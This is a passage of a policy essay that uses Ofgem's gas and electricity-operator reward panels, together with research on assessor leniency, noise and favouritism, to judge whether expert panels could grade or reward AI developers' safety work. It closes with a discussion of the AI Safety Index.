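| SGN | £162,500 | £212,500 | £187,500 | £100,000 | £662,500 |
| Cadent | £187,500 | £162,500 | £187,500 | £100,000 | £637,500 |

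The gap between the highest and lowest totals was £450,000 in both 2015 and 2018, then fell to £75,000. In 2018, Northern Gas Networks received £900,000 and SGN received £450,000, according to Ofgem's *Decision on the 2018 Gas Discretionary Reward Scheme (DRS)* (2018).

The companies may really have become more alike. Ofgem wanted them to copy each other's best projects, and they copied at least some. Cadent used a teddy bear called Safety Seymour to teach primary school children about carbon monoxide in areas with many incidents, and by 2018 all four companies had adopted the idea. If such copying closed the gap, the scheme was working as intended.

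The companies may also have learned what to write. In 2018, the panel told them that the best submissions showed a clear strategy embedded in the company's culture. In 2021, it praised the best submissions for the same thing in almost the same words. Ofgem had asked the 2018 panel to consider whether companies had responded to earlier feedback. That was reasonable, but a company can respond by improving its submission without improving its work.

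Another possibility is that the panel scored cautiously and gave similar marks to companies it couldn't confidently tell apart, as assessors often do. Ofgem's 2021 letter lists the sums awarded but not the scores, which readers can probably work out. If each category was worth £1 million and each company could win up to a quarter of that, the maximum award per company in each category was £250,000. Every award in the 2021 table is a multiple of 5 per cent of that figure. On this reading, all 12 marks for individual work were between 65 and 90 per cent.

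A ceiling of £250,000 on every award would have reduced the gap to £250,000 in 2015 and £375,000 in 2018. There was evidently no such ceiling in 2015, when Wales & West received £400,000 for its environmental work. A change in the rules could therefore explain part of the narrowing, but not most of the narrowing after 2018.

Companies' rankings also became less consistent across categories. In 2015 one company came first or joint first in every category, and another came last in all of them. The same was true in 2018, with different companies. In 2021, SGN came last on the environment and joint first on social work, while Northern Gas Networks came first on the environment and last on carbon monoxide. Strengths and weaknesses therefore partly cancelled out in the totals. The earlier panels may have been judging companies that were good or bad at everything, or they may have let a general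 impression of each company influence every mark.

Four companies and three rounds are too little evidence to choose between these explanations. A change of judges is unlikely to be the main explanation, because two of the three voting members in 2021 had also judged the 2018 round. The pandemic makes the rounds harder to compare, because the panel gave the companies credit in all categories for their extra effort during that period. Ofgem could have learned more by removing the names and dates from old and new submissions and asking a fresh panel to score them. But it would still have needed evidence of results to tell whether the companies' work had improved or only their writing.

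### Evidence that the panels wanted

The panels asked for such evidence from the beginning. Ofgem's *The gas distribution discretionary reward scheme 2008-09* covers the first round, in which the panel awarded only £0.9 million of the £4 million and gave two companies nothing. It thought the companies could have delivered more measurable benefits. SGN did have some results. It had given its emergency and repair staff personal carbon monoxide monitors, which had detected leaks on several visits made for other reasons.

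The next year's panel asked companies to quantify their benefits. The 2015 panel saw plenty of activity but wanted to know more about its impact. In 2018 the panel again asked for clearer outcomes, and said that many of SGN's projects were too early to judge. All the companies in the 2015 and 2018 rounds had passed a check that required them to have indicators of impact. Apparently a company could pass by having an indicator, whether or not it had used it to show that anything had improved.

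The companies had little to lose by disappointing the panel. After 2013, none received less than £450,000 in a round. The 2018 panel complained that the joint submission duplicated the individual ones, and the 2021 panel found that some duplication remained. Each company still received £100,000 for joint work in all three rounds.

Companies also had little to gain. If the marks worked as they appear to have, raising a mark in 2021 from 65 to 90 per cent would have earned a company £62,500 for three years' work. Ofgem put the average allowed revenue of National Grid's gas networks at about £1.24 billion a year in 2010, and that of Wales & West at £267 million. A reward that might interest Wales & West would have been negligible for National Grid. A proper study of whether a safety campaign worked could easily have cost more than a company would earn from the higher score.

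### Paying in advance instead

In 2010, the companies asked Ofgem about funding for trials in which they would give carbon monoxide alarms to vulnerable customers. Ofgem declined to raise their allowances and pointed them to the reward scheme, so that customers would pay only if the trials produced benefits or useful lessons.

This protected customers but left the companies with the risk. National Grid's trial for 45,000 customers would have cost £952,000. The company had received £100,000 for gas safety in the first round, and even in 2015 the largest award for carbon monoxide work was £300,000. A company might recover the cost of a teddy bear or a training course through the scheme, but probably not the cost of tens of thousands of alarms.

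Policy Connect, which hosts a cross-party parliamentary group on carbon monoxide, says this risk limited the number of safety projects and how quickly companies could respond to a need. For the price control that began in 2021, Ofgem abolished the scheme and introduced an allowance that companies can spend only on work on carbon monoxide and vulnerable customers. The companies draw up a strategy in advance. They cannot keep what they don't spend, so Ofgem called it a "use it or lose it" allowance.

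Ofgem first planned to provide £30 million, with a quarter reserved for joint projects, and later raised the total to £60 million, or £12 million a year over five years. The old scheme had offered an average of £1.3 million a year since 2015, which also had to cover environmental work that Ofgem now funds separately. The comparison is slightly unfair because the new allowance covers the cost of projects, while the old rewards were extra income for work already done. Still, the increase suggests Ofgem had concluded that small prizes would not produce as much of this work as it wanted.

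Reserving money for joint projects also gives the companies a stronger reason to cooperate than the panel's complaints did. But an allowance, like the research tax credits discussed earlier, pays for inputs. A company with money left near the end of the period has a reason to spend it on any project that qualifies, however weak. Ofgem kept some pressure on quality through an annual event where companies present their work, but how well they do there doesn't affect their funding.

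### The panel for the electricity system operator

Ofgem used another panel, with far more money at stake, to assess the Electricity System Operator (ESO), the organisation that balances supply and demand on Britain's electricity grid. The ESO belonged to National Grid until October 2024, when it became the publicly owned National Energy System Operator (NESO). Ofgem set up the panel under *The Electricity System Operator regulatory and incentives framework from April 2018* (Ofgem, 2018). In its report on the first year, the ESO Performance Panel (2019) noted that its scores were a recommendation. Ofgem could then award or charge the operator up to £30 million (Ofgem, 2019).

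Ofgem had no similar company to compare the operator with, so it judged the operator against published expectations and the operator's own plan. From 2021, it used five criteria: delivery of the plan, performance metrics, the views of customers and others in the industry, the benefits achieved, and value for money. Ofgem scored the operator from 1 to 5 on each of its three roles and converted the scores into money. Over two years the operator could gain up to £30 million or lose up to £12 million. Utility Week's *ESO to be funded under totex model for first price control* reports that Ofgem had considered making the possible reward larger than the penalty because people in the industry feared that heavy penalties would make the operator avoid risks.

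The table gives the results for 2021 to 2023 from Ofgem's *End of BP1 decision on ESO Performance* (2023). The metrics did not apply to the third role.

| Role | Criteria above expectations | In line | Below | Score | Reward or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the control centre | 1 | 2 | 2 | High 3 | +£1m |
| Developing markets | 0 | 2 | 3 | High 2 | −£1.2m |
| Planning the network | 2 | 2 | 0 | Low 4 | +£2m |

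The control centre role scored 3 and received £1 million, even though it fell short on more criteria than it exceeded. A score of 3 earned nothing by default, but Ofgem could adjust the amount to anything from a £0.8 million penalty to a £2 million reward. Ofgem justified the £1 million by the ambition of the original plan, to which it had given the top mark. Halfway through the period, it had suggested a low 3 and the full £0.8 million penalty. The high 3 the role finally received was worth £1.8 million more.

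The operator received only £1.8 million, or 6 per cent of the maximum, because an average performance earned nothing. In 2021 the gas companies received 67 per cent of their maximum, though not necessarily for better work. Their panel's marks converted directly into money, so a company with a mediocre mark still got a substantial reward.

Ofgem also relied less on the panel's judgement than it did in the gas scheme. For 2020–21, Ofgem and the panel both gave the control centre a score of 4, which was worth between £2 million and £6 million. The panel placed the operator in the lower part of that range because of the high cost of balancing the grid. Ofgem gave slightly more weight to how well the control room had coped with the pandemic and awarded £4 million (*Decision and Direction on the Electricity System Operator's financial incentive for 2020-21*, 2021).

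The financial rewards ended in October 2024, when the operator became a non-profit body. In its *Decision on the enduring regulatory framework for NESO* (2025), the regulator, Ofgem, rejected a suggestion to bring back financial incentives. It expected more benefit from a public assessment combined with a link to senior managers' pay. It also decided to replace the panel from April 2026 with one led by consumers and the operator's customers, which would focus on reporting their views.

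The old panel, the NESO Performance Panel, met for its last assessment in June 2026. Its report, *Performance Panel's end-scheme assessment of NESO's performance for BP3* (2026), came out on 2 September. The panel found that the operator had met expectations on six of its eight objectives, exceeded them on one and fallen short on one. The operator fell short on reforming the process by which new power plants and other projects connect to the grid, where it missed deadlines and made errors in contract offers. The panel's members began with a spread of views and reached a consensus through discussion.

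On the same day, Ofgem's *End-scheme assessment of NESO's BP3 performance* (2026) reached the same overall grade, "met expectations", even though Ofgem graded value for money, one of the two parts of its assessment, below expectations. The operator had spent £686 million against a plan of £690 million, but it stayed under the plan mostly by postponing £34 million of spending. The panel had not fully assessed value for money, although several members raised similar concerns.

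A public grade puts pressure on an organisation only if people notice the bad parts. In *Reflecting on Ofgem's assessment of NESO's performance* (Morrisey), NESO's legal director opened with the overall grade and the seven objectives on which performance was satisfactory. She accepted the criticism of connections reform and said that NESO must find a clearer way to show value for money, but did not mention that Ofgem had graded it below expectations on this.

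The panel's view of connections reform had also changed sharply within about a year. In *Performance Panel's assessment of NESO's end-scheme performance for BP2* (2025), the panel said the operator had exceeded expectations in the role that included connections, and several members praised the reform. That assessment mainly covered the design of the new process, while the later one covered its delivery. If the financial scheme had still been running, Ofgem might have paid the operator in 2025 for a reform that had serious problems soon afterwards.

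### From gas companies to AI developers

The gas companies were unusually easy to compare because they were regional monopolies doing the same job. None could take customers from another, so Cadent lost nothing by sharing its teddy bear. AI developers compete for customers and staff, so a panel that publicises one developer's method as best practice helps that developer's rivals. Developers may then leave their best work out of their submissions.

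Guaranteed revenue made the scheme easy to run. Ofgem could fund a reward by letting a company charge its customers slightly more, and those customers could not switch to another network. The companies could not leave either, and they knew Ofgem would set their next price control. An authority rewarding AI developers would have to find the money elsewhere, and might have much less power over a developer that gave incomplete answers.

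An AI safety panel would also be judging more important work. Ofgem's scheme paid for work beyond what the licences and the price control already required, so a mistaken award mostly wasted a little money. Mistakenly rewarding a developer for its main safeguards could do more harm, because customers and officials might treat the award as evidence that the developer's models were safe. Six pages and 20 minutes of questions would be a poor basis for judging those safeguards. Three years between rounds would also be too long, because developers replace their models much more often.

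Ofgem's treatment of the electricity system operator is a better precedent for companies that are hard to compare. An authority could ask each developer to publish a safety plan. It would then grade the plan's ambition, and later judge how much of the plan the developer had carried out. Grading the plan first would discourage developers from promising only what they were sure to achieve. Expensive research with uncertain results might need an allowance in advance, as the alarm trials did, and earn a reward only if it turned out well.

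The authority should also be able to reconsider its decision. In 2026, whistleblowers made allegations about how the system operator had run the grid during a heatwave in June. According to Ofgem's *Review and investigation of energy system operation during extreme heat*, a law firm was examining the operator's decisions and record-keeping. The heatwave fell outside the period that Ofgem assessed in September, but Ofgem reserved the right to change its assessment if the investigation found relevant facts. An AI scheme would need a similar right to recover money, because a developer's failures may be discovered months after the panel has met.

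## Leniency, noise and favouritism in expert assessment

Ofgem's gas companies received almost equal rewards in 2021, but the published decisions don't make clear whether their work had become equally good or the panel had stopped distinguishing between them. Studies of other assessors can help answer this, because in some of them two groups judged the same work. Economists have also explained why even honest assessors might give similar marks. Their theory starts from the problem that a firm can't go to court over a reward that depends on someone's opinion.

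### When a firm can trust a promised bonus

Suppose a government promises a developer £1 million if its experts think well of the year's safety work. The developer does the work and the experts are impressed, but the government can still save £1 million by claiming that they weren't. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, model the same temptation between an employer and a worker. If the employer refuses to pay a bonus that the worker has earned, the worker never trusts it again, and the employer loses all future profit from the arrangement. It therefore pays the bonus only if

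V(b)/r ≥ b, or V(b) ≥ rb

where b is the bonus, V(b) is the employer's expected yearly profit when it keeps its word, and r is its discount rate. Dividing by r gives the present value of receiving that profit every year from next year onwards.

In their example, a good result is worth 1 to the employer, and the worker's effort determines the chance of getting it. The yearly profit is

V(b) = b/6 − b²/12 − 0.02

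The first term is the expected value of the result. The second is the cost of the worker's effort, which the employer has to cover along with the 0.02 the worker could earn elsewhere. A bonus of 1 produces the ideal amount of effort and a profit of about 0.063 a year. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the employer needs a profit of 0.05 to make paying worthwhile, so the worker can trust the promise. At 7 per cent it needs 0.07, and the largest bonus the worker can trust is about 0.89. At 10 per cent the worker can't trust any bonus.

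The same model can allow for changes of government. Baker and colleagues show that if the arrangement has a chance q of ending after each year, a payer with an ordinary discount rate of s behaves as if its rate were (s + q)/(1 − q). The next table applies this formula to their example with an ordinary rate of 3 per cent.

| Chance each year that the scheme ends | Effective discount rate | Largest bonus the developer can trust |
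|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 1.00 |
| 2% | 5.1% | 1.00 |
| 4% | 7.3% | 0.84 |
| 5% | 8.4% | 0.56 |
| 6% | 9.6% | None |

If power changes hands every eight years on average, and half of new governments scrap the scheme they inherit, the chance of the scheme being scrapped is just over 6 per cent a year. The exact threshold depends on the invented values, but trust would collapse suddenly with other values too. A smaller bonus produces less effort, so the payer has less to lose by breaking its promise.

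Annual budgets add to the risk, because a legislature can cut the money after the developer has done the work. But officials don't personally keep what they save, so they may be less tempted than an employer to withhold a reward. Ofgem had even less to gain by refusing one, since the money came from customers' bills. An authority without such a source could protect the money from budget cuts by putting it into a separate fund before the work starts, though a later government could still appoint stingier assessors.

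Developers may not know how much a government values the scheme. Halac's *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012) analyses a payer that has private information about its alternatives. A payer with the bargaining power wants to make those alternatives look worse than they are, so that it can make credible-seeming promises and then break them. A minister who calls a reward scheme indispensable shortly before an election might be doing the same.

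The developer may also be unable to see what the experts really thought. Levin's *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003) covers this case, in which the best contracts often end the relationship after poor performance. A regulator can't do that with a developer whose models are still on the market.

A good formula can make promises of this kind harder to believe. A payer that breaks its word can fall back on the formula, and it loses less if the formula is better. In the same example, with a discount rate of 5 per cent, the largest credible discretionary bonus is 0.8 if the formula alone would bring half of the gain from ideal effort, 0.5 if it would bring 60 per cent, and zero if it would bring 70 per cent. But Baker and colleagues find the opposite when the formula is too crude to be worth using alone. Adding a small formula-based reward then makes the relationship more valuable, which lets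 the payer credibly promise a larger discretionary bonus.

### Why most assessors give similar awards

One way to remove the temptation is to make the payer spend the same amount whatever the assessors decide. MacLeod (2003), in *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation*, finds that pay should vary less when it depends on opinion than when outsiders can verify performance. Georgiadis, in *Principal-Agent Problem with Subjective Evaluations*, gives a short proof for the case where only the payer sees the result:

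1. If one verdict cost the payer less than another, it would always announce the cheaper one. An honest payer must therefore pay out the same total every time.
2. If the worker always received that total, the worker would have no reason to make an effort. Some of the money must sometimes go elsewhere.
3. Money that goes elsewhere is a loss to the payer and the worker together, so they want this to happen as rarely as possible.
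4. The worst result is the strongest evidence of poor effort. Withholding money only then provides the incentive at the lowest cost.

Every developer that avoids the lowest grade therefore receives the same amount. Suppose good safety work costs a developer £4 million and a panel gives grades from 1 to 5. A developer that does the work has a 5 per cent chance of getting the lowest grade, and one that doesn't has a 45 per cent chance. The work reduces the risk by 40 percentage points, so the developer will do it if the lowest grade costs it at least £10 million. With a £10 million penalty, a developer that does the work still loses an average of £0.5 million through bad luck.

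If the authority also withheld money for a grade of 2, it could use a smaller penalty but would impose it more often. Suppose a developer has a 15 per cent chance of a 2 if it does the work and a 30 per cent chance if it doesn't. The penalty could then fall to about £7.3 million, but the honest developer would lose £1.5 million on average. Distinguishing more finely between grades would cost more and produce no extra effort.

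The argument holds only if the withheld money goes to someone with no influence over the panel. Georgiadis notes that an employer could sell the right to this money in advance. A public authority could return it to the treasury, if the treasury doesn't choose the assessors. The model also has only two levels of effort. A scheme meant to encourage exceptional work, not just adequate work, would have more reason to distinguish between the higher grades.

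Explaining a verdict takes time, and this also encourages similar marks. *Communicating Subjective Evaluations* (Lang, 2014) models a manager who can either announce a rating or spend effort justifying it. An employee who gets a low rating may suspect that the manager is trying to save money, so the manager has to justify low ratings but not high ones. The best contract therefore gives everyone who did reasonably well the same high pay without an explanation. Lang concludes that employers may be wrong to treat generous, bunched ratings as a bias that training or fixed quotas should correct. This argument is less convincing for public money, because taxpayers may want an explanation of a high award even if the winner doesn't.

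Assessors may also be lenient because they dislike being unfair. Golman and Bhatia (2012), in *Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression*, assume that a manager tries to be accurate but feels worse about marking someone too low than too high. Suppose an assessor thinks a developer deserves either 60 or 80, with equal probability. An even-handed assessor would give 70. If the discomfort grows with the square of the error, and errors against the developer feel three times as bad as equal errors in its favour, the assessor will give 75. With better evidence, the choice might be between 68 and 72, and the same assessor would give 71. Better evidence would therefore reduce leniency even if the assessor's attitude didn't change, and a developer that provides only vague evidence may get a higher score as a result.

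### Favouritism and lobbying

Leniency matters less if every firm gets the same benefit from it. Favouritism is more harmful because it changes who wins. Prendergast and Topel (1996), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, describe a supervisor who likes some workers and dislikes others. Management has its own rough information about each worker and fines the supervisor for reports that differ from it. The supervisor's bias is then

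bias = ητ/λ

where η is how much the supervisor likes or dislikes the worker, τ is the pay attached to each point in the report, and λ is the strength of the fine.

Raising the stakes therefore makes the scores less accurate. If a panel member adds two marks to a favourite's score when each mark is worth £100,000, the favourite gains £200,000. If the authority doubles the value of a mark, the same person adds four marks, and the favourite gains £800,000. Prendergast and Topel cite evidence that supervisors in the US Navy distorted their ratings to get the outcomes they wanted.

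An authority could check its assessors more strictly, but they would then try to guess what it already believed. Suppose they expect it to think a developer deserves about 70, and they see work worth 90. If they weigh their own observation and that expectation equally, they will report 80. For work worth 50, they will report 60. An earlier version of Prendergast and Topel's paper warned that such monitoring could create "yes men".

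Their solution is to base pay less on the supervisor's opinion and more on measures that the supervisor can't influence, even if those measures are cruder. In the extreme case, where workers don't mind risk, pay depends only on management's information, and the supervisor's report only helps to decide who does which job. A regulator could similarly use a panel's findings to decide where to inspect, but not to set rewards. In the model, favouritism can also help a company, because supervisors enjoy power and will accept lower pay to have it. Taxpayers are unlikely to save money in the same way by letting panel members favour their friends.

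Personal contact seems to raise ratings. A summary by the American Accounting Association, *Subjective Performance Evaluation and Forward-Looking Implications*, describes a study of a company that fixed how many employees could receive each rating. Employees who had worked with their supervisor for longer got higher ratings, while those who differed more in age from their supervisor got lower ones. The higher ratings for longer-working pairs may not be pure favouritism, since a supervisor learns more about an employee over time and good employees may be more likely to stay.

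Prendergast and Topel take the supervisor's likes and dislikes as given, but a developer can try to change them. Milgrom and Roberts (1988), whom they cite, study the time employees waste on influencing the people who decide their pay. A lobbying campaign that raises a developer's chance of a £20 million award by five percentage points is worth up to £1 million to the developer, even though it makes nobody safer. Rivals may have to respond with their own campaigns, and the authority would then be paying for the quality of their presentations.

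A biased panel can also cause the poor performance that seems to justify its low marks. MacLeod finds that workers who face discrimination earn less and also perform worse, so comparing the pay of people with equal performance understates the discrimination. Similarly, a developer that expects low marks from a hostile panel may decide that extra safety work isn't worth the expense.

### Award fees in US defence contracts

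The US Department of Defense provides the largest body of evidence on leniency. *Defense Acquisitions* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, covers a random sample of 93 contracts from 597 active between 1999 and 2003. Each contract offered an award fee, an incentive fee set by a formula, or both. The auditors interviewed the officials responsible for each contract and compared the payments with the programmes' progress.

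They estimated that the median contractor had received 90 per cent of the available award fee. The department had paid about $8 billion in such fees, with a margin of error of up to 25 per cent. It often paid most of the fee whether a programme had exceeded expectations, met them or fallen far short. On about half of the award-fee contracts, contractors could also try again for money they had failed to earn, worth an estimated $669 million in all. A contractor that earned 80 per cent of a $10 million pool, and later 80 per cent of the remaining $2 million, would end up with 96 per cent of the pool.

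Part of the problem was that officials often judged how responsive the contractor's managers were, how good its proposals were or whether it submitted its paperwork on time, rather than whether the weapon worked and arrived on schedule. A contractor could deserve high marks for these things while its programme ran years late. One exception was the Missile Defense Agency, which tied some fees on its Airborne Laser to a successful demonstration.

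These figures don't prove that the fees had no effect. The department's own decisions, such as starting a programme before it understood the technology, also caused delays, and a contractor might have done excellent work on a badly planned weapon. The auditors also had no similar contracts without fees for comparison. But the department couldn't show that the fees worked, because it had never collected the data. The formulas had limited success, since about half of the 27 contracts with only incentive fees had missed their target price or were likely to miss it.

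GAO recommended paying award fees only for better than satisfactory work. The department replied that it was fair to pay part of the fee for satisfactory work, but agreed to issue guidance on second chances. Congress once cut the Joint Strike Fighter's budget by almost $65 million because of fees the programme had carried over, according to GAO's *Using Award and Incentive Fees Appropriately*. The White House budget office issued government-wide guidance in December 2007, but GAO later found that five large agencies did not apply it consistently.

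The FAR rules now stop officials from giving second chances, or from paying 90 per cent of the pool to a contractor they rate "Satisfactory". But officials can still rate that contractor "Very Good" instead, so the limit on payment works only if they are willing to give the lower rating.

### Two committees, the same papers

Leniency raises scores, while noise can raise or lower them. Measuring noise requires two groups to judge the same work without consulting each other. In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees, which produced 166 pairs of decisions.

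| Decisions | Papers |
|---|---|
| Both committees accepted | 22 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 |
| Both committees rejected | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 26 per cent of the papers, but most of their agreement was on rejections. Each committee accepted 43 or 44 papers, and the other committee rejected about half of them. The process was still much better than a lottery, in which two committees choosing the same number of papers would have agreed on only about 11 acceptances.

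The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin, Liang and Wortman Vaughan (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, report that the committees disagreed on 23 per cent of the papers, and that a fresh review would again have changed about half the list of accepted papers. They also estimate that making the conference more selective would make its choices more arbitrary. A prize for the single best safety project would have the same problem.

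Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, revisited its papers in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They attributed half of the variation in reviewers' scores to subjective opinion. The scores predicted how often other researchers would cite the rejected papers, but not the accepted ones. Although citations are an imperfect measure of quality, the result suggests that the reviewers could recognise weak papers but not rank good ones. If safety panels are similar, MacLeod's scheme, which penalises only the worst work, would suit them better than a prize for the best.

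Averaging marks from more assessors can reduce this noise. If half of the variation in one assessor's marks reflects differences in the work, the proportion rises to 75 per cent for the average of three independent assessors and 83 per cent for five. Assessors have to write down their marks before discussing them, because otherwise one confident assessor could lead the others to make the same mistake.

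### Two examiners, the same bank

Averaging doesn't help if an entire group of assessors is stricter than another. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) studied US banks that state and federal examiners inspect in turn. Both follow the same rulebook and rate matters such as a bank's capital, loans and management on the same scale from 1 (best) to 5. The law sets the rotation in advance, so neither the bank nor the examiners can choose who inspects next. If ratings for the same bank regularly change with the type of examiner, the difference probably comes from the examiners.

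Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners then partly offset these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. Banks reported more bad loans and higher capital ratios when a federal examiner was in charge. The gap seems to have mattered, because greater leniency by state examiners was associated with more bank failures and poorer repayment of government aid.

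Agarwal and colleagues traced the gap mainly to how much weight examiners gave to the local economy, and partly to differences in resources. They found no support for the idea that state examiners went easy on banks that might later hire them. A state examiner might reasonably worry that a harsh rating would reduce lending in a struggling town, while a federal examiner might worry more about the deposit insurance fund.

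This weakens the case for rotating assessors simply to prevent friendships with the firms. Rotation may replace one bias with another, and a developer's reward would then depend partly on which team was assessing it at the time. An authority could detect such differences by occasionally asking two teams to assess the same developer. It could then correct the scores or clarify the criteria, though it would first have to decide which team was right. In banking, later bank failures gave some indication of which assessors were right.

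### Formulas against expert predictions

Researchers can compare experts with a formula when the outcome later becomes known. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, combined 136 studies of health and human behaviour. In each, professionals made predictions or diagnoses by judgement, and a fixed rule or statistical formula did the same task. The formula did clearly better in 63 studies, the experts did clearly better in eight, and the two were about equal in the other 65. Formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and the experts' experience made little difference.

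A formula always gives the same answer for the same facts. Researchers can also fit it to thousands of past cases, while a clinician may remember the most striking ones and never learn how many of the others turned out. The experts did worse relative to formulas when they had information from interviews. That should worry anyone who expects a conversation with a developer to reveal what its documents don't, although an interview can produce new evidence for someone else to check.

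These results apply less well to AI safety for two reasons. First, researchers need past cases with known outcomes to fit a formula. They have many cases that show whether a patient relapsed, but none that show which safety practices prevented an AI catastrophe. Someone therefore has to choose the weights by judgement, and nobody can tell later whether the choice was good. Second, a developer that earns money from its score can gain by gaming the formula, whereas the patients had little to gain.

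Academic research is closer to safety work, because people disagree about its quality even years later. In the UK's Research Excellence Framework, panels of academics grade the work of universities, and the government uses the grades to help divide its research funding. *The Metric Tide* (2015), an independent review led by James Wilsdon, examined whether metrics could replace the panels. Its analysts compared the panels' grades for almost 150,000 publications and other outputs with 15 indicators, including citation counts. The indicators' results differed significantly from the panels' grades, and they covered some subjects poorly, especially in the arts and humanities. The review concluded that metrics should support expert judgement but could not replace it.

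However, the comparison treats the panels' grades as correct. If those reviewers were as inconsistent as the ones at NeurIPS, even a perfect indicator would often have disagreed with them. Traag and Waltman (2019), in *Systematic Analysis of Agreement Between Metrics and Peer Review in the UK REF*, argue for comparing whole institutions, because institutions receive the money and errors about single papers partly cancel out. They found fairly good agreement between metrics and peer review in physics, clinical medicine and public health, and thought that metrics might be an alternative to peer review in those fields. Such averaging would help much less if an authority were paying a handful of AI developers for a few large projects each.

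### The change in nuclear plant ratings

Unlike the British research review, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission replaced expert ratings with indicators. The ratings came from the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance, which the Commission set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Commission staff reviewed each plant every year or two and rated it from 1 to 3 in areas such as operations, maintenance and engineering. The Commission did not want states to use these ratings for financial rewards.

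By the late 1990s, plant owners complained that the ratings were subjective and varied with who gave them. The ratings also arrived long after the events they described and had no clear connection to the risk of an accident. Investors still paid attention to them, so owners could suffer financially from a judgement they found hard to predict or dispute. The Commission suspended the system in 1998, tested a replacement at a few plants and introduced it at all plants in April 2000.

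The new Reactor Oversight Process began with 18 indicators and rated each one green, white, yellow or red. For example, the indicator for unplanned shutdowns is green if a plant has no more than three in 7,000 hours of operation, and red if it has more than 25. Inspectors still visit the plants, and each problem they find also gets a colour, based where possible on how much it raises the estimated yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. A problem is green if it adds less than one in a million and red if it adds more than one in 10,000. A published table then determines how closely the Commission will supervise the plant.

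Owners could now see in advance what would bring more inspections, but the indicators barely distinguished between plants. GAO reviewed the process in 2006 and found that fewer than 1 per cent of the indicator results since 2001 were worse than green. Inspectors had made more than 4,000 findings, and about 97 per cent of those were green too. If the Commission had paid a bonus for green indicators, almost every plant would have collected it nearly every time. The colours were still useful for their intended purpose of deciding where inspectors should spend more time. More than three quarters of the plants had received extra supervision at some point.

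A green result could also be badly misleading. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining was holding back the high-pressure water. The plant's indicators were green because none measured corrosion of the lid. Inspectors had the authority to look for corrosion, but they had missed its significance. In 2006, the Commission changed the process so that inspectors would pay more attention to safety culture, which includes whether staff report problems and managers fix them. Inspectors again had to rely on their own judgement to assess it.

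## Experts grading AI developers so far

Seven experts graded nine AI companies in the summer of 2026 for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the Index twice a year. The panel scores companies against published criteria, but no money depends on the grades.

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June, mostly from documents the companies had published. They added press reports, benchmark results and the companies' answers to a questionnaire, and sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Six of the reviewers are academics, and the seventh, Sneha Revanur, runs a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer gave letter grades in the domains they knew best and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the reviewers'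 grades within each domain and then averaged the domain scores, on a scale where an A is 4 and an F is 0.

| Company | Score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Answered the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | F | Yes |
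| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | No |

The Index's reviewers were not lenient, and no company got an A in any domain. US defence contractors, by contrast, typically collected most of their award fees. The officials grading them were under pressure to be lenient, because they had to keep working with the contractors and a low grade cost the contractors money. A panel that handed out rewards to AI developers would face more of that pressure than the Index's reviewers do.

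The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers agreed. A C could mean that everyone gave a C, or that half gave an A and half an F. The published comments show some disagreement. For companies that disclosed little about their governance, some reviewers found nothing to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there.

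Some of the grades also depend on reviewers' views on unsettled scientific questions. One reviewer argued against relying on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because "detection is not prevention". A developer that had based its safety programme on interpretability would do badly with that reviewer and might do well with another. The choice of reviewers therefore partly determines which research gets credit.

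Small differences in score can change a developer's letter grade. OpenAI scored 2.28, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. (One passage of the Index gives it a C+, but the tables list a C.) Even if all seven reviewers had graded every domain, one reviewer raising a single grade by a full letter would have added about 0.024 to OpenAI's score, probably enough for a C+. Such a small change hardly matters in a league table, but it would matter if a C+ earned a developer £10 million more than a C.

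### Companies that did not answer

The four companies that ignored the questionnaire took the bottom four places. Companies that neglect safety may be less willing to discuss it, or the reviewers may have had too little evidence to give these four credit for the work they do. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it struggles to distinguish poor disclosure from poor safety work. It also cannot verify what companies say about themselves, so it assumes that their official reports are true.

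Mistral told AFP that the Index doesn't suit its approach, because it releases open models that anyone can download and modify. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times", according to AFP's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral's objection is partly right, though it doesn't excuse leaving the questionnaire blank. A company can't monitor how people use a model that runs on their own computers, so it will score lower on any indicator that rewards monitoring. But the lack of monitoring may also make the model more dangerous, in which case the low grade is fair.

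A public authority could not copy all of the Index's indicators. One credits companies for answering the institute's own questionnaire. Another concerns whether they endorsed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe. An advocacy group may reasonably ask about that, but a government that paid companies for endorsing a political position would risk a lawsuit.

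### Grading by explicit criteria

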